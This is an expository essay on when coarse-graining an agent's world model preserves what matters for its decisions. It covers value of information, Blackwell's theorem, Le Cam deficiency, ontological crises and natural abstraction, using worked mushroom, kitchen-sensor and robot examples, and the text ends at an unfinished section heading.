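# When does coarse-graining an AI's world model preserve what matters for its decisions?

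## The question and the terms needed to state it

A world model is an agent's representation of the states the world can be in, how those states change and what the agent would observe. The agent can be a person with a map, a robot in a warehouse or a language model at work on a long task. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) requires that a learned world model's internal state cover more of the world than the current observation does, change over time in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflect the effects of the agent's actions. A program that labels photographs is not a world model, because it doesn't represent how the world changes.

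Every world model leaves out most of the world, because reasoning about more detail takes more time. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a hiker returning to a tent. The hiker could treat each pace along the river bank, and each tilt of the head, as a new state of the world. But six states, including the bridge, the camp and a few stretches of wood, are enough for finding the way back, with a handful of moves between them. The hiker can ignore shifting clouds and a passing bird because they don't change the route. The same six states would not be enough for other purposes, such as finding dry firewood.

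The hiker's simplification is a coarse-graining, a map that sends several states of a finer description to one state of a coarser one. The states or variables that a world model uses make up its ontology, a narrower sense of the word than the philosophical one, an account of what exists. An agent's goal often depends on its ontology. As de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, designers may specify the goal by assigning utilities to the states of the agent's model. An agent that merges the wrong states may therefore choose badly, and one that replaces its model with another that uses different variables may be left with a goal that no longer refers to anything. When does such a simplification or replacement preserve what the agent needs to choose well and keep pursuing the same goal?

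### Four mushrooms

A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a probability distribution over states, and a utility for each action in each state. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a forager picks a mushroom that is equally likely to be any of four kinds, with these utilities:

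| Action | Tasty | Bland | Mildly poisonous | Deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 3 | 1 | −2 | −10 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell | 4 | −1 | −10 | −10 |

For now, the forager has nobody to sell mushrooms to. A forager who cannot tell the kinds apart should leave the mushroom, since eating it has an expected utility of −2. One who can tell all four kinds apart eats the tasty and bland ones and leaves the rest, for an expected utility of (3 + 1)/4 = 1.

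Now suppose the forager learns only whether the mushroom is safe or poisonous. The policy "eat if safe" still earns 1. Suppose instead that the forager sees only cap colour, and that tasty and mildly poisonous mushrooms have pale caps while bland and deadly ones have dark caps. Eating a pale one is worth 0.5 on average and eating a dark one −4.5, so the forager eats only the pale ones and earns 0.25 overall. The loss from coarse-graining is the best expected utility attainable with the fine description minus the best attainable with the coarse one. It is 0 for the safe-or-poisonous description and 0.75 for cap colour.

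The two groupings carry the same amount of information, so the amount doesn't explain why one is worth 1 to the forager and the other 0.25. Mutual information measures, usually in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. Each grouping cuts four equally likely kinds of mushroom down to two, so each carries exactly one bit about the kind. The engineer Ronald Howard criticized information measures on the same grounds in 1966, and Marschak's *Economics of Information Systems* (1969) quotes the passage with approval. In Howard's example, if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information, because the measure depends only on probabilities, not on consequences.

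Now suppose a dealer offers to buy mushrooms on the terms in the last row of the table. A fully informed forager sells the tasty ones, eats the bland ones and leaves the poisonous ones, earning (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 on average. A forager who knows only whether a mushroom is safe gets an average of 2 from eating a safe one and 1.5 from selling it. This forager therefore eats the safe ones and still earns an average of 1 across all mushrooms. Grouping tasty and bland mushrooms together as safe lost nothing before the dealer arrived, but now loses 0.25, although neither the mushrooms nor their probabilities have changed.

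### The rule for a single choice

Write p(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state. With the fine description, the agent picks the best action state by state. With the coarse one it has to settle on a single action for each group; call the best such action b(g) for group g. The loss is then

loss = Σ p(s) × [max u(a, s) − u(b(g), s)],

where the sum runs over all states, the maximum runs over all actions, and g is the group that contains s. No bracket can be negative, since no action beats the best one in a given state. The sum is therefore zero only if every bracket with p(s) above zero is itself zero, which means that b(g) is a best action in every member of g that can occur. Conversely, if some action is best for all those members, the agent can take it for the whole group and give up nothing. So a grouping loses nothing in a one-shot choice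 exactly when each group has one action that is best for every member that can occur.

Grouping mushrooms as safe or poisonous passes this test until the dealer arrives, when "sell" becomes best for tasty mushrooms and "eat" stays best for bland ones. A group can still pass if some of its members have several best actions, since they all need to share only one. If a member that doesn't share the group's best action is rare, the expected loss is smaller, but it is zero only if that member has zero probability.

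The derivation assumes that the fine description determines the state. Often even the fine information leaves some doubt, and the rule then applies to beliefs about the state. Wang (2026), in *Revelation Control*, proves the general form: coarse information loses nothing exactly when some policy that uses only the coarse information is optimal given the fine information. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, reach the same condition for an agent with given starting beliefs. They show that a signal has no value to the agent exactly when one action is best under those beliefs and remains best after everything the agent might learn. In their example, one action has a payoff of 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, a second has a payoff of 2 in both states, and a third has payoffs of 0 and 2.5. The second action is best at even odds, and it stays best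 while the probability of state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5. A signal that moves this probability from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6 is therefore informative about the state but has no value for this choice.

For a choice between two actions, Wang also gives the size of the loss. Within each group, each action's advantage is summed over the members that favour it, weighted by their probability within the group. The group's loss is the smaller of the two sums. With no dealer present, a pale cap gives 1.5 in favour of eating (half of 3) and 1 in favour of leaving (half of 2), so the loss is 1. A dark cap gives 0.5 in favour of eating and 5 in favour of leaving, so the loss is 0.5. The two colours are equally common, so the average loss is again 0.75. The deadly mushroom's −10 contributes little to this figure because the forager avoids all dark caps and so loses only a bland meal there.

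### When one choice leads to another

Most agents act more than once, and the theory of repeated decisions starts from the Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A Markov decision process adds a reward at each step and actions that affect those probabilities. It usually also discounts later rewards, so that they count for less. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state for an agent that follows the policy.

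In this setting, Abel measures the loss from coarse-graining as value loss, which is the value of the best policy on the true states minus the value of the best policy that uses only the merged states. Regret, by contrast, is the reward that the optimal policy would have collected on average over a run of a given length minus the reward that the agent did collect. An agent that represents every relevant state still accumulates regret while it learns. The loss from coarse-graining is the part that learning cannot remove as long as the agent keeps the same coarse states.

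The one-shot rule is not enough when the forager also has later choices to make. The forager should leave both poisonous kinds today, so today's choice doesn't require telling them apart. But if mildly poisonous mushrooms grow near tasty ones and deadly ones grow alone, the forager needs that distinction to decide where to search tomorrow. Wang describes the general failure, in which a summary supports the right action now but merges situations that will call for different actions later.

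If the states in each group share an optimal action, a policy that prescribes that action for each group is optimal. But an agent can still arrive at a worse policy if it plans with a coarse model that averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the merged states. Abel cites a theorem to this effect by Li and colleagues, who rank types of grouping from strict ones, whose members all have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group, to loose ones, whose members share only a best action. Planning with the coarse model preserves the optimal policy for the strict types and for some looser ones that also require members to agree in value. It does not always do so for groupings by best action alone, so whether a grouping is lumpable, meaning that the merged states keep well-defined dynamics, is a separate question from whether its members share a best action.

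### Where detail can be dropped

Marschak treats a decision as a chain from event to observation to action, with a benefit that depends on the event and the action. Detail can be lost at several points in the chain, and a grouping that is harmless at one point may reduce the benefit at another.

Information can be missing from the signal. The forager who sees only cap colour still has a world model that distinguishes four kinds of mushroom, and can reason about what a pale cap makes likely. Better eyesight or a test kit would supply the missing information without changing the model.

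Detail can be lost from the model's states. If the model contains only "safe" and "poisonous", the forager can hold beliefs only about those two states. In poor light, one mushroom might be equally likely to be tasty or mildly poisonous, and another equally likely to be tasty or deadly. Eating the first has an expected utility of 0.5 and eating the second −3.5, but the coarse model gives both a 50% chance of being safe. So a grouping that loses nothing when a perfect observer reports it can lose a good deal when it is used to represent uncertain beliefs. Marschak merges events only if they give the same utility as each other under every available action. This condition is stricter than requiring the events to share a best action, and merging under it preserves each action's expected utility whatever the evidence, because that utility then depends only on the total probability of the merged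 events.

Outcomes, the consequences of taking an action in a state, can also lose detail. A forager who classes every poisoning as "ill", with a utility of −2, will calculate that eating an unidentified mushroom has an expected utility of 0, the same as leaving it. The true expected utility is −2. The forager's observations and probabilities are correct, but the utility assigned to "ill" is too high for the average poisoning.

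Finally, an agent can drop detail from its history. Few agents can consult everything they have observed and done, so they keep a summary. A summary is sufficient for a quantity if it keeps all the information that the full data hold about that quantity. Kim separates summaries that are sufficient for predicting future observations from those that are sufficient for control, meaning the choice of actions. Two histories can lead to identical forecasts of observations and still differ in the rewards that actions will bring, if those rewards depend on something that never shows up in the observations. Kim notes that the exact probability of each hidden state given the history is sufficient for both uses, provided that the agent also knows how states change, what observations they produce and what rewards they give. A shorter summary may be sufficient for prediction but not for control, or the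 reverse.

### Keeping a choice, keeping every choice, keeping the goal

"What matters" for an agent's decisions can mean three things. The weakest requirement is that the agent does as well after coarse-graining as before in one decision problem. If the agent chooses only once, the rule above fully determines whether this requirement is met.

A designer who does not know what the agent will later have to decide may want the coarse-grained model to preserve the best choice in every possible decision problem. If the agent can observe the state exactly, this requirement rules out merging any states. For any two kinds of mushroom that can occur, someone could offer a bet that pays 1 on one kind and −1 on the other, with the option to decline. A forager who had merged the two kinds would do worse on this bet than one who could tell them apart. For two imperfect signals, Blackwell's theorem gives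 the condition under which one serves every decision problem at least as well as the other. In practice, a designer usually has more than one decision problem in mind, but not all of them.

New options do not always make losing detail more harmful. If a dealer paid 5 for any mushroom, selling would be best for all four kinds, so every grouping would be harmless. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) gives a general condition under which information becomes at least as valuable as before: an action that was best on the agent's starting beliefs is still best once new options arrive. If no such action is still best, information can become more or less valuable. The dealer in the table meets the condition. Eating was best for a mushroom known only to be safe, and it still was after he came, so knowing whether the mushroom was tasty or bland could not become less valuable.

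Preserving the goal itself is a third requirement. The other two assume a utility for each action in each state of the fine description, and concern how much of that utility the agent can still obtain. When a new model replaces an old one, the agent may no longer have such a utility. De Blanc imagines an agent built on classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the terms that define its goal no longer have a clear meaning in its model, even though it now predicts the world better.

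The forager would be in the same position with a new field guide that classified mushrooms by their chemistry and had no entry for "tasty". The forager would first need a translation map, which is a function, possibly a random one, from the states of one ontology to the states of the other. Even a good map can leave it unclear what utility the new states should have. If the guide splits the old "tasty" into two compounds, one of them addictive, the old utility of 3 applies to both only because the forager had never had to tell them apart.

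## Two noisy sensors: Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a designer can fit an agent with only one of two sensors, A or B. Both respond to the same state of the world, both sometimes give misleading readings, and the designer does not know what decisions the agent will face. By Blackwell's theorem, A serves every decision problem at least as well as B exactly when B is a garbling of A. B is a garbling of A if an agent could simulate B's readings by processing A's, perhaps with added randomness, without observing the world again.

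Here a sensor is a table with a row for each state and a column for each reading. Each entry is the probability of that reading in that state, so every row sums to 1. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a simple example. One device reports which of two states holds and is right three times in four. A second device takes two such readings independently. An agent with both readings can discard one of them, and the other has the same probabilities as the first device's reading, so the first device is a garbling of the second.

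In symbols, a sensor with table Q is a garbling of a sensor with table P if Q = PM for some matrix M. Each row of M gives, for one reading of P, the probabilities that the agent replaces it with each reading of Q. M must be the same in every state because the agent does not know the state.

A sensor can rank higher in the Blackwell order without being worth more for a particular decision. If the two states are equally likely and a correct guess pays 1, both devices earn 3/4 on average. The double reading is right nine times in ten when its two readings agree, but when they disagree the agent can only guess, so it does no better overall. If the agent can instead bet on either state, winning 1 if right and losing 4 if wrong, or decline to bet, it should decline after a single reading, because the expected payoff of betting is 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. When two readings agree, the expected payoff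 is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the agent should bet. They agree with probability 5/8, so for this decision the double reading is worth about 0.31 and the single reading is worth nothing.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never better than the original, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sensors with finitely many readings. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many readings.

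### The proof

One direction of the theorem holds because, if Q is a garbling of P, an agent with P can imitate an agent with Q. Given any rule for acting on Q's readings, the agent takes a reading from P, uses M to draw a synthetic reading of Q, and applies the rule to it. In every state, the synthetic reading has the same probabilities as a real one, so the agent earns the same expected utility as it would with Q. Its best rule for P therefore does at least as well.

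For the other direction, suppose Q is not a garbling of P. The task is to construct a decision problem in which Q does better. Treat each table as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pair of state and reading. The garblings of P form a convex set, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two garblings is carrying out a third. The set is also closed and bounded, and Q lies outside it. A flat surface can therefore separate the two, which means that there are weights w(s, y), one for each state s and reading y of Q, such that

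Σ w(s, y) Q(s, y) > Σ w(s, y) G(s, y) for every garbling G of P.

Let the n states be equally likely, let the agent have one action for each reading of Q, and let action y in state s have utility n × w(s, y). If an agent with Q takes the action named by its reading, its expected utility is the left-hand side. An agent with P must use a rule that assigns probabilities to actions after each of its readings. Such a rule is a table M, and its expected utility is the right-hand side with G = PM. Every rule available with P therefore gives a lower expected utility, so P is not at least as good as Q for every decision.

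Börgers (2023) proves the same step in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* using a game in which one player chooses how to garble P and an opponent chooses actions and losses that expose any difference between the garbled P and Q. Both proofs use equally likely states, so a sensor that is at least as good for every utility in that case is at least as good whatever the states' probabilities.

### Groupings and sufficient summaries

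A grouping of states is a noiseless sensor whose reading is the group that contains the true state. Grouping A ranks at least as high as grouping B in the Blackwell order exactly when A refines B, meaning that each group in A lies inside a group in B. If A refines B, A's reading determines B's, so B is a garbling of A. If it doesn't, some two states share a group in A but not in B. Any processing of A's reading gives the same output probabilities in both states, so it can't reproduce B's reading, which differs between them.

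Neither of the forager's two groupings, safe or poisonous and pale or dark, refines the other. Knowing whether a mushroom was safe was worth more for deciding what to eat, but knowing its cap colour would be worth more for selling to a buyer who wanted pale mushrooms for a display. Four kinds of mushroom allow 15 groupings. Refinement ranks the grouping that separates all four kinds above the rest and the one that separates none below them. The other 13 form 78 pairs, of which refinement ranks only 18.

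A summary of data is always a garbling of the data, since the agent computes it from the data alone. If the data are also a garbling of the summary, the two serve every decision equally well, and the summary is sufficient for the state. This happens when, given the summary, the omitted detail has the same probabilities in every state. An agent that discarded the detail could then draw a random substitute from those probabilities and lose nothing. With the double reading, the number of readings that favour each state is sufficient for the state. The order of a split result carries no information about the state, because each order has probability 3/16 in both states.

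Blackwell showed that a summary always has this property if it lists the probabilities the agent would assign to the states after the reading, had it started by treating them as equally likely. The agent can therefore merge any two readings that lead to the same list, whatever goals it later has. But the guarantee covers only utilities that depend on the states in the table.

### A heat sensor and a smoke sensor

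Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, constructed two sensors that are equally informative about a coarse state but not equally useful for a decision that depends on a finer one. They number the states and readings. With names in place of the numbers, the setting could be a kitchen with clear air, cooking smoke or a fire. A heat sensor and a smoke sensor each either stay quiet or sound an alarm, and the agent can consult only one of them. The joint distribution is:

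| State | Heat sensor | Smoke sensor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | quiet | quiet | 1/4 |
| Clear air | alarm | quiet | 1/8 |
| Cooking smoke | quiet | alarm | 1/4 |
| Cooking smoke | alarm | quiet | 1/8 |
| Fire | alarm | alarm | 1/4 |

Each sensor is quiet half the time, and the two readings are independent. The coarse state is whether there is a fire, and there is a fire exactly when both alarms sound. Each sensor is therefore quiet with probability 2/3 when there is no fire, and always sounds when there is one. This makes the two sensors equally good for any decision whose utility depends only on whether there is a fire.

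They differ on the finer states:

| Probability of staying quiet | Clear air | Cooking smoke | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sensor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Smoke sensor | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent can open a window, which helps with cooking smoke, or call the fire brigade, which helps with a fire. In clear air neither action matters. The utilities are:

| Action | Clear air | Cooking smoke | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
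| Open the window | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Call the fire brigade | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the heat sensor is quiet, clear air and cooking smoke are equally likely and a fire is impossible, so the agent should open the window. When the sensor sounds, the probabilities of clear air, cooking smoke and fire are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the agent should call the brigade. The expected utility is 1/2 in each case, so the agent's overall expected utility with the heat sensor is also 1/2.

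When the smoke sensor is quiet, clear air has probability 3/4 and cooking smoke 1/4. Opening the window is still best but earns 1/4 on average. When the sensor sounds, cooking smoke and fire are equally likely, and either action earns 1/2 on average. Overall, acting on the smoke sensor earns 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

The smoke sensor is better at recognising clear air, the one state in which the agent's choice makes no difference. It is worse at separating cooking smoke from fire, which call for different actions. In cooking smoke, an agent using the heat sensor opens the window two times in three. An agent using the smoke sensor does so only one time in three if it calls the brigade at every alarm.

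An agent that knew for certain whether there was a fire would earn 5/8, as much as one that knew the exact state, because opening the window is a best action in both states without a fire. The grouping passes the test for a single choice, but passing is not enough when the agent is unsure which group it faces, as with the mushrooms in poor light.

Even a smoke sensor with no noise can be worth less than the heat sensor. In a further example, adapted from Rauh and colleagues, the three states are equally likely. The smoke sensor is always quiet in clear air and always sounds otherwise, while the heat sensor is quiet half the time when there is no fire and always sounds in a fire. The agent must decide whether to send in a cleaner, which has a payoff of 1 in cooking smoke, −1 in a fire and 0 in clear air. When the smoke sensor sounds, cooking smoke and fire are equally likely, so the sensor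 is worth nothing for this decision. When the heat sensor is quiet, there is no fire and the agent can safely send the cleaner. Using the heat sensor therefore earns the agent 1/6 on average.

### Why more bits are not enough

Processing a reading can't increase its mutual information with the state. This is the data-processing inequality, and it implies that a sensor higher in the Blackwell order carries at least as many bits about the state as one below it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds that a summary of a reading keeps all the bits about the state exactly when it is sufficient.

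The converse fails. In the kitchen, the smoke sensor carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the heat sensor about 0.31, yet the heat sensor is better for the window decision. This happens because bits measure uncertainty in one way, while each decision problem has its own measure. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) defines the uncertainty in a decision problem as the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve with its current beliefs. Entropy, measured in bits, is the special case where the agent reports a probability for each state and is scored with a logarithmic penalty. More mutual information therefore means better performance on that forecasting task. A sensor ranks higher in the Blackwell order only if it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much on every such measure.

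Which sensor carries more bits can also depend on how likely the states are. If clear air is impossible and the other two states are equally likely, the heat sensor carries about 0.46 bits and the smoke sensor about 0.19. This contradicts a lemma in the paper by Rauh and colleagues, which implies that the smoke sensor carries at least as many bits as the heat sensor under every distribution over states. Their proof recalculates the heat sensor's table for each distribution, but comparing two given sensors requires keeping both tables fixed. Their broader point still holds, because they also cite 1975 work by Körner and Marton showing that one sensor can carry more bits than another under every distribution without ranking above it in the order.

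### Coarse-graining what a sensor responds to

We can turn the smoke sensor into the heat sensor by coarse-graining its input. Suppose a device between the kitchen and the smoke sensor registers only whether there is a fire. If there is none, the device exposes the sensor to clear air or cooking smoke with equal probability. The sensor then stays quiet with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 in both states without a fire and never stays quiet in a fire, which matches the heat sensor's table. Coarse-graining the input therefore raises the smoke sensor's value for the window decision from 3/8 to 1/2. Rauh and colleagues call this paradoxical because one expects coarse-graining only to destroy information.

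Blackwell's theorem still holds here, because it concerns processing after the sensor has responded. The agent could do that processing itself, so it can't gain by having it done in advance. The device acts earlier. It changes what the sensor responds to, and so the probability of each reading in each state, without making the agent forget anything. An agent that holds only a reading from the smoke sensor can't imitate the device, because it would first have to know whether there was a fire. In the tables, a garbling multiplies P on the right, while a change of input multiplies it on the left.

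A simpler example in the same paper makes this less surprising. A sensor always recognises state B but mistakes state A for B one time in ten. The states are equally likely, and recognising A is worth 2 while recognising B is worth 1, so the expected payoff is 1.4. Swapping the states before the sensor responds moves its errors to B, where they do less harm, and raises the expected payoff to 1.45. Neither version is a garbling of the other, and with the payoffs reversed the original would be better.

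Rauh and colleagues describe a related paradox. The heat sensor responds only to whether there is a fire, and the smoke sensor is just as informative about that, yet the heat sensor can be the better choice for deciding whether to open the window. The two sensors are equally good only when utility depends on nothing but the action and whether there is a fire. The utility of opening the window also depends on whether there is cooking smoke to clear.

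The difference matters for an agent whose world model contains only "fire" and "no fire". Such a model might assign opening the window a utility of 1/2, its average when there is no fire. The agent would then expect to get 1/2 with either sensor, but it would actually get 3/8 with the smoke sensor. The average of 1/2 no longer applies when the smoke sensor is quiet, because clear air is then more likely than cooking smoke.

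### The price of asking for every utility

The lecture notes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* state that the Blackwell order generally leaves signals unranked. How often it does so depends heavily on the number of states. Suppose two sensors have two readings each, and each sensor's probability of an alarm in each state is drawn uniformly at random. The chance that one sensor is a garbling of the other is then 2/3 with two states and zero with three.

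The change occurs because a garbling of a sensor with two readings has only two free numbers, the probabilities of reporting an alarm after each original reading. With two states, a sensor is a point in a square, and its garblings fill part of the square. With three states, a sensor is a point in a cube, but its garblings form only a flat sheet, so a randomly drawn sensor will almost surely lie outside it.

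*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives an exact test for which sensors rank below a sensor that has as many readings as there are states. With three states, an agent's possible beliefs form a triangle, and each reading moves the agent's belief to a point in it. If a sensor's three readings lead to the corners of a smaller triangle, it ranks above exactly those sensors whose readings all lead to beliefs inside that smaller triangle. A sensor with only two readings leads to two points, and any garbling of it produces beliefs on the line segment between them.

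Blackwell ended his 1951 paper with an example of how fragile this makes the order. One sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. It ranks above another two-reading sensor only if the other's alarm probability in the middle state is exactly the average of its probabilities in the outer two. A sensor with alarm probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 therefore ranks below it, but one with 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 does not. That last sensor barely responds to the state, but in some decision problem it does better than the first, even if only slightly.

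Taking more readings from two sensors may not make one rank above the other in Blackwell's order. Liu compares a sensor whose alarm probabilities in three states are 1/2, 1/5 and 4/5 with one whose probabilities are 1/2, 2/5 and 11/15. If any one state is ruled out, the first sensor ranks above the second. With all three states possible it does not, and Liu proves that this remains true however many independent readings the agent takes from each.

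### How far one sensor falls short

A yes-or-no ranking treats a negligible shortfall and a disastrous one alike. Le Cam's deficiency measures the size of the shortfall. In each state, the distance between Q and a garbling of P is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of readings. The garbling's error is this distance in the state where it is greatest. The deficiency of P relative to Q, written δ, is the smallest error that any garbling of P can achieve. It is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. Van Rooyen notes that linear programming can compute it.

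The deficiency limits how much utility an agent can lose by having P instead of Q:

best expected utility with Q − best expected utility with P ≤ δ × (highest utility − lowest utility).

The bound holds because an agent with P can again imitate an agent with Q, using the garbling of P closest to Q. In each state, their choices can then be matched so that they differ with probability at most δ, and a different choice lowers utility by at most the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. No number smaller than δ would make the bound hold for every decision problem.

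The smoke sensor's deficiency relative to the heat sensor is 2/9, so with utilities between 0 and 1 the agent loses at most 2/9 in expected utility by having the smoke sensor instead of the heat sensor. It lost 1/8 in the window decision. It loses the full 2/9 if clear air, cooking smoke and fire have probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and it gets utility 1 for saying correctly whether there is cooking smoke and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then 13/18 with the heat sensor and 1/2 with the smoke sensor, which is no better than having no sensor. The heat sensor's deficiency relative to the smoke sensor is 1/3, so each is a poor substitute for the other in some decisions.

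In Blackwell's fragile example, the sensor with alarm probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 falls short of the nearly useless one by only 0.0025, while the nearly useless one falls short of it by about 0.485. These deficiencies make a designer's choice easy unless the stakes are extreme, whereas the Blackwell order alone leaves the sensors unranked and gives no reason to prefer either.

The bound on the loss grows with the range of utilities. A deficiency of 0.0025 is negligible if utilities lie between 0 and 1, but if one possible outcome has a utility of −10,000, the bound allows a loss of about 25. The designer therefore needs some idea of the worst outcome the agent could cause before relying on a small deficiency. If the designer can also specify which goals the agent might have, the sensors need to be compared only on those goals, and many pairs that the Blackwell order leaves unranked can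 then be ranked.

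## A small memory that must serve many goals

An agent with limited memory has to decide which details of the world to keep. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, studies this decision with a simple game. An agent sees the state of the world, stores one of k messages, and later acts on the message alone. Its utility depends on the state and the action. The questions are how the agent should group states under messages and whether agents with different goals would group them the same way.

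The limit matters only if k is smaller than both the number of states and the number of actions. If there is a message for every action, for example, the agent can store the action it will take. Choosing messages at random never helps, because in each state the agent could store whichever message leads to the better action. The agent therefore only has to choose how to sort the states into at most k groups. The post treats all states as equally likely and assumes that the agent makes the best use of each message.

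### One goal at a time

Every grouping is the best one for some goal. For any given grouping, such a goal has one action for each group, with utility 1 if the action matches the group that contains the state and 0 otherwise. The given grouping always gets utility 1, and any other grouping with as many messages gets less. So unless goals are restricted in some way, there is no general answer to which details a small memory should keep.

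Even for a single goal, the best grouping can change completely as memory grows. The post gives an example with twelve states, which could be parcels with three possible weights and four possible destinations. A robot scans a parcel and later puts it in a bin. The right bin for its weight is worth 4, the right bin for its destination is worth 5, and any other bin is worth 0. If the robot's memory can hold one of only three messages, it should store the weight and earn 4 every time. If it stored the destination instead, it would have to confuse two of the four and would earn 3.75 on average. With four messages, it should store the destination and earn 5 every time. Weight and destination are unrelated, so the new grouping keeps none of the information in the old one.

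An extra message always helps until the agent can take the best action in every state, but each gain need not be smaller than the last. In another of the post's examples, six states form a grid of two rows and three columns. Naming the right row is worth 8, naming the right column is worth 21, a wrong answer is worth −1,000, and declining to answer is worth 0. The agent can get at most 0 with one message, 8 with two and 21 with three. If it first separated the rows and could then only split one of them further, it would get about 10.2 with three messages, less than half of what it could get by regrouping the states from scratch.

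### Goals that depend on part of the world

By Blackwell's theorem, one grouping serves every goal at least as well as another only if it refines the other. If two different groupings have the same number of groups, neither refines the other, so no grouping of a given size is best for every goal unless we consider a narrower range of goals.

Suppose goals can depend only on the agent's action and on some system within the world, such as whether there is a fire in the kitchen. For each memory, *Natural Abstraction* tabulates the probability of each message in each state of the system, averaged over everything else. Memory A serves all these goals at least as well as memory B exactly when B's table is a garbling of A's. This condition is weaker than Blackwell's, so it ranks more pairs of memories, including the heat sensor and the smoke sensor, which tie if goals depend only on fire.

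Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they proved much less. They assumed that the regulator could see the system's state, and they counted it as successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the best regulator without needless randomness responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that merely copies its input or always takes the same action also responds to each state in a fixed way.

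In Wentworth's repaired theorem, the regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first round, it stores a message. The second round determines which game it plays, and it then acts using both the message and the second-round information. Payoffs depend on the system and not directly on the first-round observation. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and stores as little information as it can. The games must also be varied enough that, whenever two first-round observations lead to different beliefs about the system, the regulator should play differently in at least one game.

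Under these conditions, the regulator stores the same message after two observations exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for the system's states. If the probabilities are the same, each game has the same solution after both observations, and separate messages would waste memory. If they differ, sharing a message would make the regulator choose worse in some game. Suppose rain is 20% likely after one morning sky and 60% likely after another. If both skies shared a message, the regulator couldn't tell when to take a bet that is worth taking only if rain is more than 40% likely. Two different skies that both make rain 60% likely can share a message.

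*Natural Abstraction* derives the same theorem from the order for restricted goals. A memory with one message for each possible belief permits the best action under every goal. A memory with fewer messages must merge two observations that lead to different beliefs, so it no longer permits the best action under some goal. At these smaller sizes, the best grouping again depends on the goal.

The post also disputes Wentworth's description of the stored message as a model. The message could be just the label "3", and the rule that turns messages and games into actions could contain the knowledge that 3 means a 60% chance of rain. The probabilities must be somewhere in the agent, but not necessarily in its memory. Someone looking for the agent's world model only in its memory could therefore miss most of it.

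### When all goals share one world

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of agents will learn to reason about the world with the same concepts. The results so far seem to count against it, but they allow a goal to assign any utility to any pair of state and action. Agents in the same world usually care about the outcomes of their actions, and the same causes operate for all of them. The post therefore adds a fixed rule for the probability of each outcome given the state and action, and lets goals differ only in the utilities they assign to outcomes. One memory then serves every goal at least as well as another if and only if it lets the agent produce every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does.

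Its main example has twenty states, one for each combination of a four-valued variable and a five-valued variable. The agent could be a robot that wants one of ten spare parts. It can order any part through a terminal, which requires that day's password (one of four), or by radio, which requires that day's channel (one of five). An order with the wrong password or channel fails, and the terminal also loses one order in a hundred. The robot learns the day's password and channel in the morning but can store only one of k messages until it places its order.

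With four messages, the robot should store the password, which gets it the part it wants 99% of the time. If it used the four messages to store information about the channel instead, it would succeed only 80% of the time. With five messages, it should store the channel and will always succeed. These success rates don't depend on which part the robot wants, so at each of these sizes the same grouping is best for every goal. But the password and the channel are unrelated, so a robot with four messages and a robot with five would remember nothing in common about the day.

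Keeping the old distinctions lowers performance only slightly here. A robot with five messages could keep the four passwords, reserve the fifth message for days with one particular channel, and succeed 99.2% of the time. The parcel robot would lose more by keeping its old distinctions. If it kept the three weights and used its fourth message for one destination, it would earn 4.25 instead of 5.

Robots with different goals can also stop agreeing on the best grouping as memory grows. In a variant of the post's environment, the passwords are unchanged, but a van replaces the radio. The van brings one of the ten parts each day and always hands it over. With four messages, every robot should store the password. A robot with a fifth message should reserve it for days when the van brings the part it wants, which raises its success from 99% to 99.1%. Robots that want different parts therefore need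 different groupings.

The post shows that when goals disagree about which memory is better, majority preferences can form a cycle, with most goals preferring one memory to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Averaging utility over goals avoids this. For example, if one memory lets a robot order any of ten parts and another lets it order any of three different parts, the first does at least as well on average over any mix of goals that treats all thirteen parts alike, though a robot that needs one of the three would still be better off with the second.

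These environments prove that agreement is possible, but the post acknowledges that its author built them for that purpose. It is harder to tell whether real environments resemble them using a model that treats the world as a bare list of states. Natural latents, discussed later, instead depend on how the parts of the world are related. Another forum post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, defends a more modest view. It compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures, and warns that changing an agent's architecture or training could undo the similarity.

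### From good performance back to a model

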